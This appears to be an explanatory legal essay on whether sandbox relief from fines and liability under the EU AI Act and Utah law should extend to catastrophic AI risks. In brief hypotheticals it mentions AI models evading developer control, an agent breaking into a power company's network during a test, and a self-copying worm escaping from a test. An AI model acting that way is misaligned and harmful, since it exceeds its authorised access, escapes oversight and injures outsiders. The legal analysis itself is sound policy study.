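# Whether regulatory sandbox relief from fines and liability should cover systemic and catastrophic AI risks

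## What a regulatory sandbox relieves and which harms are at issue

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision and on agreed conditions. The firm usually gets advice and some protection from penalties, and the regulator sees the technology early. The model comes from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, set out its plan in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). By 2025 there were more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology worldwide, including 31 national programmes focused on AI, according to a count cited in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.

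Whether the state should promise a company protection during a test is a harder question for the most capable AI models than for a payments app. A failed test of such a model could kill many people, do irreversible damage, or injure people who had never heard of the test. The answer depends on exactly what the state promises and who would be worse off because of it.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which a public authority lets a provider develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision. A written plan sets the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that regulators often admit between four and twenty organisations at a time, and that testing lasts from three months to two years.

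A start-up might have a credit-scoring tool that uses rent payments and phone bills to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, but not know whether the tool complies with the rules on lending and discrimination. In a sandbox, it might lend to 500 applicants over six months, tell each of them that a new model is scoring them, and send the regulator monthly figures on refusals and defaults. It might also keep every loan under €2,000, so that total lending stays below €1 million. If the tool rejects older applicants unfairly, a loan officer can reopen their files and the regulator can stop the trial.

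Relief gives the start-up a reason to take part. A firm that opens its test records to a regulator gives it evidence of any rule the firm has broken, so without some promise about penalties, a cautious firm would keep its tests private or not run them. Ferguson (2016), presenting the FCA's plans, listed worry about how the regulator would react to new products among the barriers to testing.

### Fines, damages and prosecution

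A firm that breaks the law may face an administrative fine, a claim for damages, a criminal prosecution, or all of these for the same act.

A regulator imposes an administrative fine on those who break a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. The money goes to the public, for instance into a state fund for consumer education and training under *Utah Code § 13-68-402*. American statutes often call money that an attorney general recovers through the courts a "civil penalty", but it works like a fine because the victim does not receive it.

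Civil liability is the duty to compensate people one has harmed. The injured person brings the claim and keeps the money. In most cases that person must prove fault, which the Council of the European Union (2024) describes as a wrongful act or omission by whoever caused the damage. The Council also warns that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI can make fault difficult or prohibitively expensive to prove. Some laws instead impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. California has taken a smaller step. Since January 2026, a defendant there may not argue that the AI acted autonomously, but may still contest causation and foreseeability (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026).

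Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute, and a conviction can lead to prison. A regulator's goodwill does not rule out prosecution, since prosecutors usually decide for themselves whether to bring charges. Providing financial services without authorisation is a crime in Britain, so the sandbox option that Ferguson listed for unauthorised firms was a restricted authorisation, which makes the test lawful from the start.

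The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent shows how these consequences combine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, provides for penalties under the Act, leaves room for criminal prosecution, and preserves the remedies that national law gives to the person in the image. A rule against double punishment restrains the state where both sanctions are criminal in nature, but it does not affect the victim's claim, because compensation is not a punishment.

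### The kinds of relief

The broadest relief is a *waived rule*, which lets a firm do what the law would otherwise forbid. Utah's statute, in the version set out in the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), allows written agreements under which a firm may use an AI product despite a law or rule that would otherwise prevent it. The firm must still meet every requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify. The AI Act, by contrast, does not provide for authorities to waive its requirements, and its flexibility lies in limited sanctions, as Genicot (2025) points out in *Implementing AI Regulatory Sandboxes*.

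A *waived or reduced fine* leaves the rule in force but removes some or all of the penalty. The AI Act uses this method. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, exempts participants from administrative fines for infringing the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to third parties. A *cure period* gives the firm a set time to correct a violation before it faces any penalty.

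In a *no-action letter*, a regulator states that it does not intend to bring enforcement action over a described activity. The letter applies only to the regulator that signs it. In its account of the British plans, the law firm Pinsent Masons distinguishes these assurances from waivers, which permit tests that do not comply with existing rules.

These four are forms of enforcement relief, in which public authorities waive, reduce or delay their own rules and penalties. A *bar or cap on damages claims* is liability relief, which limits what an injured person can recover. The two are easily confused. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum writes that sandboxes can offer "a degree of legal immunity for liability or penalties", which covers both. Neither Article 57 of the AI Act nor Utah's statute contains an express bar or cap on victims' claims.

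| Relief | Who grants it | Who bears the cost if harm follows | Can a victim still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived rule | The agency in charge of the rule, under powers from the legislature | The firm, if the victim can prove a claim without relying on the rule; otherwise the victim | Usually, but perhaps not for breach of the waived rule |
| Waived or reduced fine | The legislature in advance, or an agency by agreement | The firm, through damages; the public forgoes the fine | Yes |
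| Cure period | The legislature in advance, or an agency by agreement | The firm, including for harm done before the correction | Yes |
| No-action letter | The regulator that signs it | The firm | Yes |
| Bar or cap on damages claims | Normally the legislature | The victim: the whole loss under a bar, the excess under a cap | No under a bar; only up to the limit under a cap |

Where the table lists the firm as the payer, that holds only if the victim can prove the claim and the firm can pay. Otherwise, the victim bears the loss. Utah's statute disclaims state responsibility for losses that arise from a participant's involvement, so the state would not pay in the firm's place.

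Waiving a rule can also relieve a firm of liability, because courts often treat the breach of a safety rule as evidence of fault, and some statutes let an injured person sue for the breach itself. Suppose a rule required a human to check every refusal of credit, and an agency waived it for the start-up's trial. An applicant whom the tool wrongly refused could still claim that the firm had been careless, but could no longer point to the missing check as a breach of law.

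Sandboxes can also strengthen protection for customers who take part. *Built on sand?* (2015), by the law firm RPC, lists four options that the FCA considered for protecting customers. One relied on their informed consent, another set protection and compensation case by case, and a third kept the ordinary complaint and compensation schemes. The fourth would have required a firm to agree in advance to compensate customers for any losses and to prove beforehand that it had the capital to do so. This last option is coherent because the regulator relaxes its own enforcement but requires better security for the people at risk. All four options, however, concerned only customers, not people outside the test.

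### Systemic and catastrophic risk

Regulators first built sandboxes for products like the one in the credit-scoring trial. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the AI Act as a new and unique setting for sandboxes because AI poses such a broad range of risks. Two legal definitions cover the most severe of these risks.

The AI Act's term is systemic risk, which Article 3(65) ties to the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. A risk is systemic if it meets these conditions:

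- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that depend on it.

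The definition sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage. It applies to models, whereas the Act's sandboxes admit AI systems, so it becomes relevant in a sandbox when a firm brings in a system that runs on one of the leading models.

California chose numbers. SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the largest models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI legislation, adds that the incident must involve the model in at least one of these ways:

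- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing without such oversight what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, and does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The current threshold of more than 50 people is a legislative choice, and the harm itself does not change at that number.

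The two definitions only partly overlap. If hundreds of lenders built a leading model into their software and it wrongly marked down millions of loan applicants, the effect on fundamental rights might well count as a systemic risk in Europe. It would not count as a catastrophic risk in California, where the law largely excludes bias, misinformation and privacy, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

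SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to publish, report or follow the required safety documents at $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that makes a risk catastrophic under the act. Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty, and the act leaves other rights and remedies unchanged. If a firm caused $1 billion in damage, waiving one such penalty would save it far less than barring damages claims.

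### Scale, irreversibility and people outside the trial

The case for relief weakens when a possible harm is very large, irreversible, or borne by third parties, meaning people who neither run the test nor agreed to take part. Discussions of AI catastrophe often raise these features together, but a harm can have one without the others.

Harms from a sandbox test differ in size, in whether they can be undone, and in whether the people harmed agreed to take part. A bank testing a payments app on two million consenting customers might overcharge each of them €50 by mistake, a total of €100 million, but it could use its records to refund them. In a trial of dosing software, a single patient who consented might die of an overdose. A delivery robot on a supervised test might bend the wheel of a parked bicycle whose owner had agreed to nothing, and the repair would cost €80. A computer worm that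 escaped from a test could cost strangers billions, though many of them could restore their files from backups. An engineered pathogen would cause mass deaths among people with no connection to the test, so the harm would be large, irreversible and borne by people who never agreed to it.

Each feature undermines a different safeguard. Harm on a large enough scale cannot be fully compensated, because a firm can pay only what it and its insurers have. Lawyers and economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. A cure period does not help when harm is irreversible, because it presupposes a violation that the firm can still put right. Damages are also of limited use then, since money does not restore a life. Consent does not protect outsiders, because they have not given it. The AI Act defines informed consent as the agreement of a "subject",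 a person who participates in real-world testing.

The ordinary limits on a trial also fail to contain catastrophic harm. Utah's agreements may restrict the number and type of users and the area of use. These limits work well for the credit-scoring tool, because a trial with 500 borrowers can misjudge at most 500 people. With a worm or a pathogen, the number of participants does not limit the number of victims. Harm can also spread beyond the territory of the authority that granted the relief, and the Future of Privacy Forum observes that a Utah waiver does not protect against liability under the law of California or another country.

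### Whose penalties, and whose claims

The debate over relief is partly about whether the state may waive fines, which belong to the public. Whether it may also waive damages claims is a separate question, because those belong to the people who suffered the loss.

When the state waives a fine, it gives up something of its own. The main objection is practical, that the threat of a fine may have made the firm more careful, which benefited everyone near the test. When an authority waives a firm's liability to third parties, the two strike a bargain at the expense of people who had no part in it. This second waiver needs a justification addressed to those people, or something in return, such as a guaranteed fund, so a good argument for waiving fines is not enough to justify waiving liability.

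A promise of leniency from the regulator can still leave outsiders much less protected, even if they keep their right to sue. That right is of little use against a bankrupt start-up, or when nobody can trace an outbreak to its source. In those cases, outsiders may depend mostly on the rules and the regulator's threat to enforce them.

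## What the EU AI Act's sandbox clause forgives and what it leaves in place

Article 57(12) of the AI Act covers both fines and damages in three sentences. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended other parts of Article 57 in July 2026 but left this paragraph unchanged. How well it protects third parties depends on which fines it waives and on what a damages claim is worth when the product that caused the harm was never on sale.

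### Fines and damages under Article 57(12)

In the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, participants "remain liable" under existing EU and national law for damage that the experiment inflicts on third parties. "Remain" means that victims keep any claims they already have, but the sentence creates no new claim and does not make the firm strictly liable. A cyclist hit by a test vehicle must still find a rule that gives a right to compensation and prove what it requires.

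The Act exempts a firm from fines if it observes the sandbox plan and the terms of its participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Suppose a start-up's plan allows it to test a credit-scoring tool on 500 borrowers. If the authority advises it to drop postcodes from its data and it does so, no authority may fine it even if the tool turns out to infringe the Act in some other way. If it secretly keeps the postcodes, it loses the exemption. Good faith qualifies only the duty to follow guidance, however. If the start-up lends to a 501st borrower by mistake, it has not observed its plan, and the text contains no exception for small slips.

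A firm that meets the conditions is entitled to the exemption, however severe the harm. A participant that followed the plan would be protected from a fine under the Act whether its system killed fifty people or misjudged a single borrower. Regulators therefore have to guard against severe harm earlier, through their choice of participants, the content of the plan and their power to stop the test.

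The clause does not make clear whether the exemption from fines covers a company that already sells a system and brings a new version into the sandbox. Both "providers and prospective providers" remain liable, but the sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers", and such a company might count as either. An authority would probably treat it as the prospective provider of the new version, since the reasons for the exemption apply equally to it, but a strict reader could reach the opposite conclusion.

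The exemption covers only administrative fines and leaves prosecutors' powers in place. Article 99 also allows for warnings and non-monetary measures, and Article 57(11) preserves the authorities' corrective powers, so an authority can still order a firm to change a system.

The last sentence of the paragraph extends the exemption to fines under other EU and national laws, if the authority responsible for the law in question actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. For the credit-scoring start-up, this could be worth more than the exemption from AI Act fines. Fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and Article 57(10) requires the data protection authority's involvement whenever a sandboxed system processes personal data. A consumer-credit regulator that took no part could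 still fine the start-up under lending law.

Participants can avoid large fines. Italy set up its national system of supervision by a decree of October 2026. Lonz's *IA, le aziende rischiano fino a 35 milioni di euro di sanzioni* reports that fines there can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches such as failing to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Article 57(12) does not exclude prohibited practices from its protection against fines, although no authority should approve a plan that contains one.

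For the sandboxes' typical participants, though, the exemption from fines will make little difference at first. National sandboxes must be running by 2 August 2027. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices only from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 2(8) also excludes most pre-market testing from the Act, except tests in real-world conditions, so a firm that tests in its own laboratory seldom risks a fine under the Act.

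### Who gets in, and who stops the test

On 10 November 2026 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which sets common rules for all AI Act sandboxes. Its recitals (the introductory paragraphs explaining the law), reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), open the sandboxes to any provider or prospective provider within the scope of the AI Act. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, while authorities may charge larger firms the cost of the service. According to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report on the regulation, an applicant must show that its system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially.

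Under Recital 14, authorities choosing among applicants should consider how novel the system is, which legal or practical obstacles it faces, what regulators could learn, and how the public would benefit. The recital does not list the scale of possible harm. An authority may add criteria if they are reasonable, proportionate and justified by the sandbox's aims, so it could reject a test that put outsiders in serious danger. It would have to give its reasons, and the firm could appeal. Otherwise, authorities consider risk mainly through the sandbox plan, which should specify safeguards for the particular project.

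Once a test is under way, Article 57(11) requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If effective mitigation is impossible, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Newmoney reports that the implementing regulation goes further, requiring authorities to order a suspension when serious and irreparable risks emerge. They must also give the AI Office, without undue delay, adequate reasons for suspending a project.

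Compulsory suspension removes an awkward choice from a regulator that has spent months helping a firm and must, under the same Article 57(11), use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". But the duty to suspend applies only if the risk is irreparable as well as serious. A computer worm that shut down thousands of businesses for a week might not qualify if they could all restore their files, and the regulator would then have to decide for itself whether to suspend.

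Suspending a test works only if the authority can act before most of the harm is done. In the credit trial, the monthly figures would reveal unfair refusals early enough for that. But a program that copies itself across the internet could do most of its damage before anyone at the authority had read the first alert. For that kind of hazard, the conditions that apply before the test starts matter far more than the power to end it.

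None of the regulation's 26 recitals mentions fines or compensation. The Commission could not have changed the rules on either in this regulation, because an implementing act ranks below the law it implements. According to Europalov's text, leaving a sandbox neither authorises a firm to market the system nor creates a presumption that the system complies with the Act. Inspectors should take the exit report "positively" into account, but a firm facing a damages claim cannot present it as a certificate of safety.

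### Testing on the public

A sandbox may include testing in real-world conditions. Article 58 requires the authority to agree specific terms and safeguards with the participant before authorising such a test. Article 60 sets more detailed conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems outside sandboxes. Article 57(5) brings the testing plan from Article 60 into the sandbox plan where relevant, and Article 76(2) requires authorities to check compliance with Article 60 inside sandboxes too.

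Under Article 60, a test needs an approved plan and may normally last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Test subjects must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would prevent the test, but they must then have no negative effect on the subjects. Article 60(4)(k) also requires that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded, which bears directly on irreversible harm.

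The credit-scoring tool easily meets the reversibility requirement, since a loan officer can overrule a refusal. Dosing software could pass if a doctor reviewed each recommendation before giving the drug, but would fail if it controlled the pump directly, because nobody can undo an overdose. Inside a sandbox, Article 76(2) lets the authority relax the time limit and the special protection for vulnerable participants. It doesn't let the authority relax the consent or reversibility requirements, which suggests that the legislators considered these two the least negotiable.

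Article 60(9) makes the tester liable under existing law for "any damage" caused by the test, while Article 57(12) refers only to damage to third parties. The difference helps people who agreed to take part. A borrower in the credit trial might not count as a "third party", but a firm could hardly argue that by consenting to a test of the software, the borrower had also given up the right to compensation.

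These conditions leave a gap for catastrophic risk. Article 60 covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, such as recruitment, credit, policing or medical devices. A general-purpose programming agent that can run commands on the internet is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. An authority could insist on reversibility when it agrees the terms for testing such an agent under Article 58, but Article 60 would not oblige it to. The consent rule also would not help the owner of a computer that the agent attacked by mistake.

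### Whether the exemption reaches systemic risk

Systemic risk, the large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has its own rules in Articles 51 to 55. Article 51 sets out which models pose it. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. These duties apply to the company that provides the model, whereas sandboxes admit AI systems, the products built on models.

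The Commission enforces the duties itself. Article 101 allows it to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Legal 500, that power applies from 2 August 2026. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The procedural rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They cover access to models, the choice of independent experts and the provider's right to answer preliminary findings.

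By November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers urged EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. Relief from fines under Article 101 would therefore be valuable to providers.

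A company that develops a leading AI model is very unlikely to get an exemption from fines through a national sandbox, because the typical participant builds a product on somebody else's model. Suppose a start-up tests a hospital scheduling assistant that runs on a leading model. The start-up can qualify for an exemption for its own infringements. The model's developer meets none of the conditions, because it has not joined the sandbox and has no sandbox plan to follow.

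The AI Office's own sandbox is a harder case. Article 57(3a), added by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lets the AI Office set up a sandbox at EU level for systems under Article 75(1), which covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. In proposing the regulation, the European Commission (2025) also wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. A frontier developer could apply to the sandbox with an agent that runs on its own newest model. The AI Office would then guide the company on the agent while also supervising the model.

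A company facing an Article 101 fine could argue that Article 57(12) protects it. The clause rules out fines for "infringements of this Regulation", and the duties on model providers are part of the Regulation. Its reference to "the authorities" does not exclude the Commission. Under Article 57(3a), references to national authorities in the sandbox chapter mean the AI Office where relevant, so the guidance a company must follow to qualify for the exemption would come from the Commission's own staff. The company could also argue that it would be unfair for the Commission to fine it for doing what the AI Office told it to do, since EU law protects expectations based on precise assurances from an EU institution.

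The arguments on the other side are stronger. The sandbox plan concerns an AI system, so compliance with the plan does not show that the company assessed the risks of the model or secured it against theft. Article 101 gives the Commission the power to fine, and Article 57(12) mentions neither that article nor the Commission. The reinterpretation in Article 57(3a) applies only within the sandbox chapter and only "where relevant", while the duties on models and the fines for breaking them are in other chapters. European courts also read exceptions narrowly.

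The purpose of sandboxes also suggests that testing one new product in a sandbox should not suspend the penalties for a model already in worldwide use. *Recital 139*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, places sandboxes in the "development and pre-marketing phase". A model that already serves customers across Europe is past that phase, even if its provider builds a new agent on it.

The exemption therefore most likely covers only the AI system, and the Commission can still fine a participant over its model. The distinction may be hard to apply, because one failure can breach the rules for both systems and models. If a participant's agent breaks into a power company's network during a test, the cause might be poor access controls in the agent or a dangerous tendency in the model that the participant should have found. The participant would have an incentive to blame the system to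 avoid a fine.

The AI Office could remove the doubt without new legislation by making compliance with Article 55 one of the terms of participation on which the exemption depends. A company that neglected its duties as a model provider would then lose the exemption for its system as well.

Even on the narrow reading, the exemption can apply to harm on a systemic scale. It doesn't cover the legal duties on models, but it has no exception for a sandboxed system that does enormous damage through a fault of its own. If the company followed its sandbox plan, it would owe no AI Act fine for that fault, and outsiders would have to rely on civil liability.

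### What "remain liable" is worth

A victim's strongest claim would come from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

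Several rules lighten that burden. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts it. Neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude this liability towards the victim, so a sandbox authority could not offer to cap it.

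Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data that they use only for professional purposes. If a computer worm escaped from a test and stopped factories and ports across Europe, the directive would not cover most of the loss. An applicant who was wrongly refused a loan could not claim either, because discrimination and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

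A manufacturer may also escape liability for harm caused by a test before marketing. Under Article 11(1)(a) of the directive, it is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and sandboxes exist for products at this stage. The AI Act seems at first to support this defence, because it provides that a real-world test under the proper conditions does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service.

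That provision applies only "within the meaning of this Regulation", however, and the Product Liability Directive defines putting a product into service separately, as its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment, if it was not on the market before. The start-up that lends real money based on its scoring tool's output seems to meet this definition, as does a company that carries passengers in a test vehicle.

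Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support different sides on when a product has been "put into circulation", the phrase used in the previous directive. In *Veedfald* (2001), fluid made by a Danish hospital pharmacy ruined a donated kidney before the transplant. The hospital's owner argued that the fluid had never been in circulation because it had never left the hospital's control. The Court disagreed, since the hospital had used the fluid in treating a patient. In *O'Byrne* (2006), a case about a vaccine, the Court held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process in the form offered to the public. A developer whose unfinished model escaped from an internal test would rely on *O'Byrne* to argue that testing was still part of production.

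A supervised trial with real customers therefore probably falls under strict liability, while an accident inside a laboratory may well not. This division is unfortunate for catastrophic risk, because an escaped worm or a leaked pathogen design could come from a test with no customers, and its victims might have no claim under the directive. They might still sue the provider of a model that was already on sale, since that model is itself a product, but this does not help if an unreleased model caused the harm.

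Even when the directive applies, a firm may argue in its defence that scientific knowledge when it released the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Where the defence remains, it suits sandbox participants particularly well, because many tests are meant to find faults that nobody yet knows how to detect.

A victim without a product liability claim must rely on national law, which usually requires fault. In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code covers careless injury to life, health, property and similar rights, but generally not purely financial loss. Italy's Civil Code has a general fault rule in Article 2043, but under Article 2050 anyone who carries on a dangerous activity must pay for the harm unless they prove that they took every suitable precaution. If an Italian court classed a frontier-model test as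 a dangerous activity, the developer would bear that burden of proof, whereas a German claimant would ordinarily have to prove carelessness. When harm crosses a border within the EU, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, so victims of the same accident could have different rights.

Taking part in a sandbox can make fault harder to prove. A firm that followed a regulator's guidance has good evidence that it acted with reasonable care, and a judge may hesitate to call it negligent for running a test that the regulator had reviewed. Article 57(12) leaves the victim's legal claim intact, but the conduct that earns the exemption from fines can also defeat that claim. This effect is weaker under the Product Liability Directive, where complying with a regulator is a defence only if a legal requirement itself made the product defective.

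In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed in tests before a system is marketed lost more than most, because they may have no product liability claim to use instead.

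Italy has acted on its own. Its AI law of September 2025 required the government to protect injured people, including through rules on the burden of proof, and Legislative Decree 160/2026 covers proof of causation. Rules on causation matter most when the victim can identify the firm but cannot see inside its system, and they do not help when the source of the harm is untraceable or the firm is insolvent.

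### Whether retained liability keeps firms out

Sandboxes are voluntary, so regulators learn nothing from one that no firm wants to enter. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* names attractiveness to providers as one of three challenges that member states face, along with capacity and coordination. Firms have an obvious complaint about Article 57(12), which leaves them as liable for damage as competitors that stayed outside, even though they must open their tests to a regulator, accept its conditions and perhaps wait months for a place.

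Retained liability does not in itself make a sandbox less attractive, because a firm that tests on the public without one owes the same damages and can also be fined. It could deter firms from entering only if the sandbox made claims more likely to succeed. That concern has some merit, because a supervised test leaves records, and a log showing that the firm ignored a warning would be very useful to a claimant.

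The Act already limits that risk. Confidentiality rules protect what participants tell the authority, and the exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree. A careful firm may even welcome the records, which can show that it took precautions. The national sandboxes are not due until August 2027, so the claim that liability will keep firms out of them is largely a prediction. For a trial that lends less than €1 million in total, the possible damages are small enough to insure. Firms have much more to fear from liability when a test could injure thousands of outsiders, but if a firm would run such a test only if someone else bore the loss, the authority has good reason to refuse it. How much the prospect of damages makes firms careful is a question for economics.

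Others object that the Act protects victims too little. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and cites recent warnings of catastrophic loss of control. The objection has force against Article 57, which does not require participants to carry insurance or show that they could pay a judgment. The lack of such a requirement is also in some tension with the admission rules, which give priority to small firms and start-ups, the participants most likely to be unable to pay damages after a serious accident.

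Sandbox confidentiality reassures firms but makes it harder for victims to find evidence. Authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes or abstracts of those reports. The full reports cover incidents, but a public abstract may not identify the test that injured a particular person. Victims fare a little better against foreign companies. Newmoney reports that participants from outside the EU must appoint a representative within it, and where the Product Liability Directive applies, an injured person can sue a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative.

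Both complaints concern the same sentence, but they call for different remedies. Better guidance can help firms that stay away because they fear unclear rules, without leaving anyone else worse off. But if firms stay away because they could not pay for the harm they might cause, a cap on damages would only shift the loss to the victims. To protect those victims, an authority could already require insurance or a guarantee in proportion to the worst plausible accident, because Article 57(5) requires appropriate safeguards in every sandbox and firms must agree the terms of participation with the authority. The FCA considered a similar requirement to protect customers in 2015. In an AI sandbox, the cover would have to extend to outsiders too, and for some tests no insurer would offer enough.

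## What Utah and other American sandboxes have relieved

Utah has been signing agreements with AI companies since December 2024, while Europe's national AI sandboxes are not due until August 2027. At least seven companies have signed, all in health care or mental wellness. Their agreements show which rules officials relax in practice and how much harm officials have been willing to risk.

### Utah's statute after H.B. 320

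H.B. 320, in force since 6 May 2026, moved the sandbox's main provision from § 13-72-302 of the Utah Code to § 13-72-401 and rewrote parts of it. Under the new text, anyone who uses or wants to use AI in the state may apply for "regulatory mitigation", the statute's name for relief granted by written agreement. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox, but the head of the agency responsible for the rule being relaxed must also sign the agreement.

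An applicant must show that it has the necessary technical skill and enough money to meet its obligations "during testing", which does not clearly include a court judgment two years later. It also needs a plan to monitor and minimise the risks it has identified, and a test whose size and length reflect those risks. Finally, the statute requires it to show potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks. The office's public guide, *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, requires that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, but an official who wanted to approve a dangerous test could rely on the statute's weaker wording.

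Every agreement must limit the scope of use. The 2024 text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, required limits on the number and types of users and on territory. H.B. 320 turned these into examples of what the limits "may include". An agreement can now restrict a test in another way, such as by listing permitted drugs, without capping the number of people exposed. The public guide still presents limits on user numbers and location as compulsory.

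The relief may consist of permission to use a product despite a rule, a cure period, reduced fines, or other terms that suit the product. The 2024 definition also covered when a company might have to pay users restitution for their losses, but H.B. 320 deleted that item. The office can probably still require restitution under its general power to set terms, and the deletion doesn't take away anyone's right to sue, but officials no longer have a statutory prompt to consider restitution.

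H.B. 320 also repealed the duty, which appears in FindLaw's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory*, to report consumer harm immediately. Reporting now depends on the terms of each agreement, although the office must conduct regular audits. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and the office may extend it twice, so a test can run for up to three years.

Legal requirements that an agreement does not expressly waive or modify still apply. A company that breaks the law or its agreement faces all the usual civil and criminal penalties. The office may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, which gives it considerable leverage because it can withdraw the relief without proving a breach.

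The 2026 law added a second instrument, the joint interpretation agreement, in which the company, the office and the responsible public body agree on how an existing provision applies to an AI product. The public body can be a state agency, a local government, a state-funded school or university, or the judiciary. Suppose a rule requires a professional to review every treatment plan, and a company wants its staff to check computer-generated summaries instead. Regulatory mitigation would let the company proceed even if checking summaries did not satisfy the rule, whereas a joint interpretation agreement would record the signatories' view that it did. Both instruments have the same eligibility tests, audits and time limits.

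A favourable interpretation could be worse for an injured person than a waiver, because it lets the company tell a court that it complied with the rule, whereas a company that accepts a waiver has more or less conceded that it needed permission to depart from it. Courts normally decide for themselves what the law means, and the injured person never signed the agreement, but a judge might still give weight to the regulator's reading.

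### ElizaChat and Dentacor

Utah's first agreement, signed on 2 December 2024, was with ElizaChat. The company was developing an app that schools could offer to teenagers to help them manage emotions, improve relationships and set goals (TechBuzz News, 2024). Such conversations can turn into mental health therapy, which requires a state licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company has 30 days to correct the problem if the app accidentally provides therapy. In exchange, ElizaChat must follow data privacy standards and maintain a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults.

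The worst plausible outcome is the death of a suicidal student whom the app failed to refer to an adult. A cure period suits the licensing breach because the company can change how the app responds. It would not help a student who had already died, so the referral protocol has to work from the first day.

The state then partnered with Dentacor in May 2025 to explore AI in dental care, according to Government Technology. The National Law Review describes an agreement on diagnosing specific dental conditions. As with ElizaChat, the person most at risk is the user, since a wrong diagnosis could lead to needless drilling or leave a serious infection untreated.

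### Doctronic's prescription renewals

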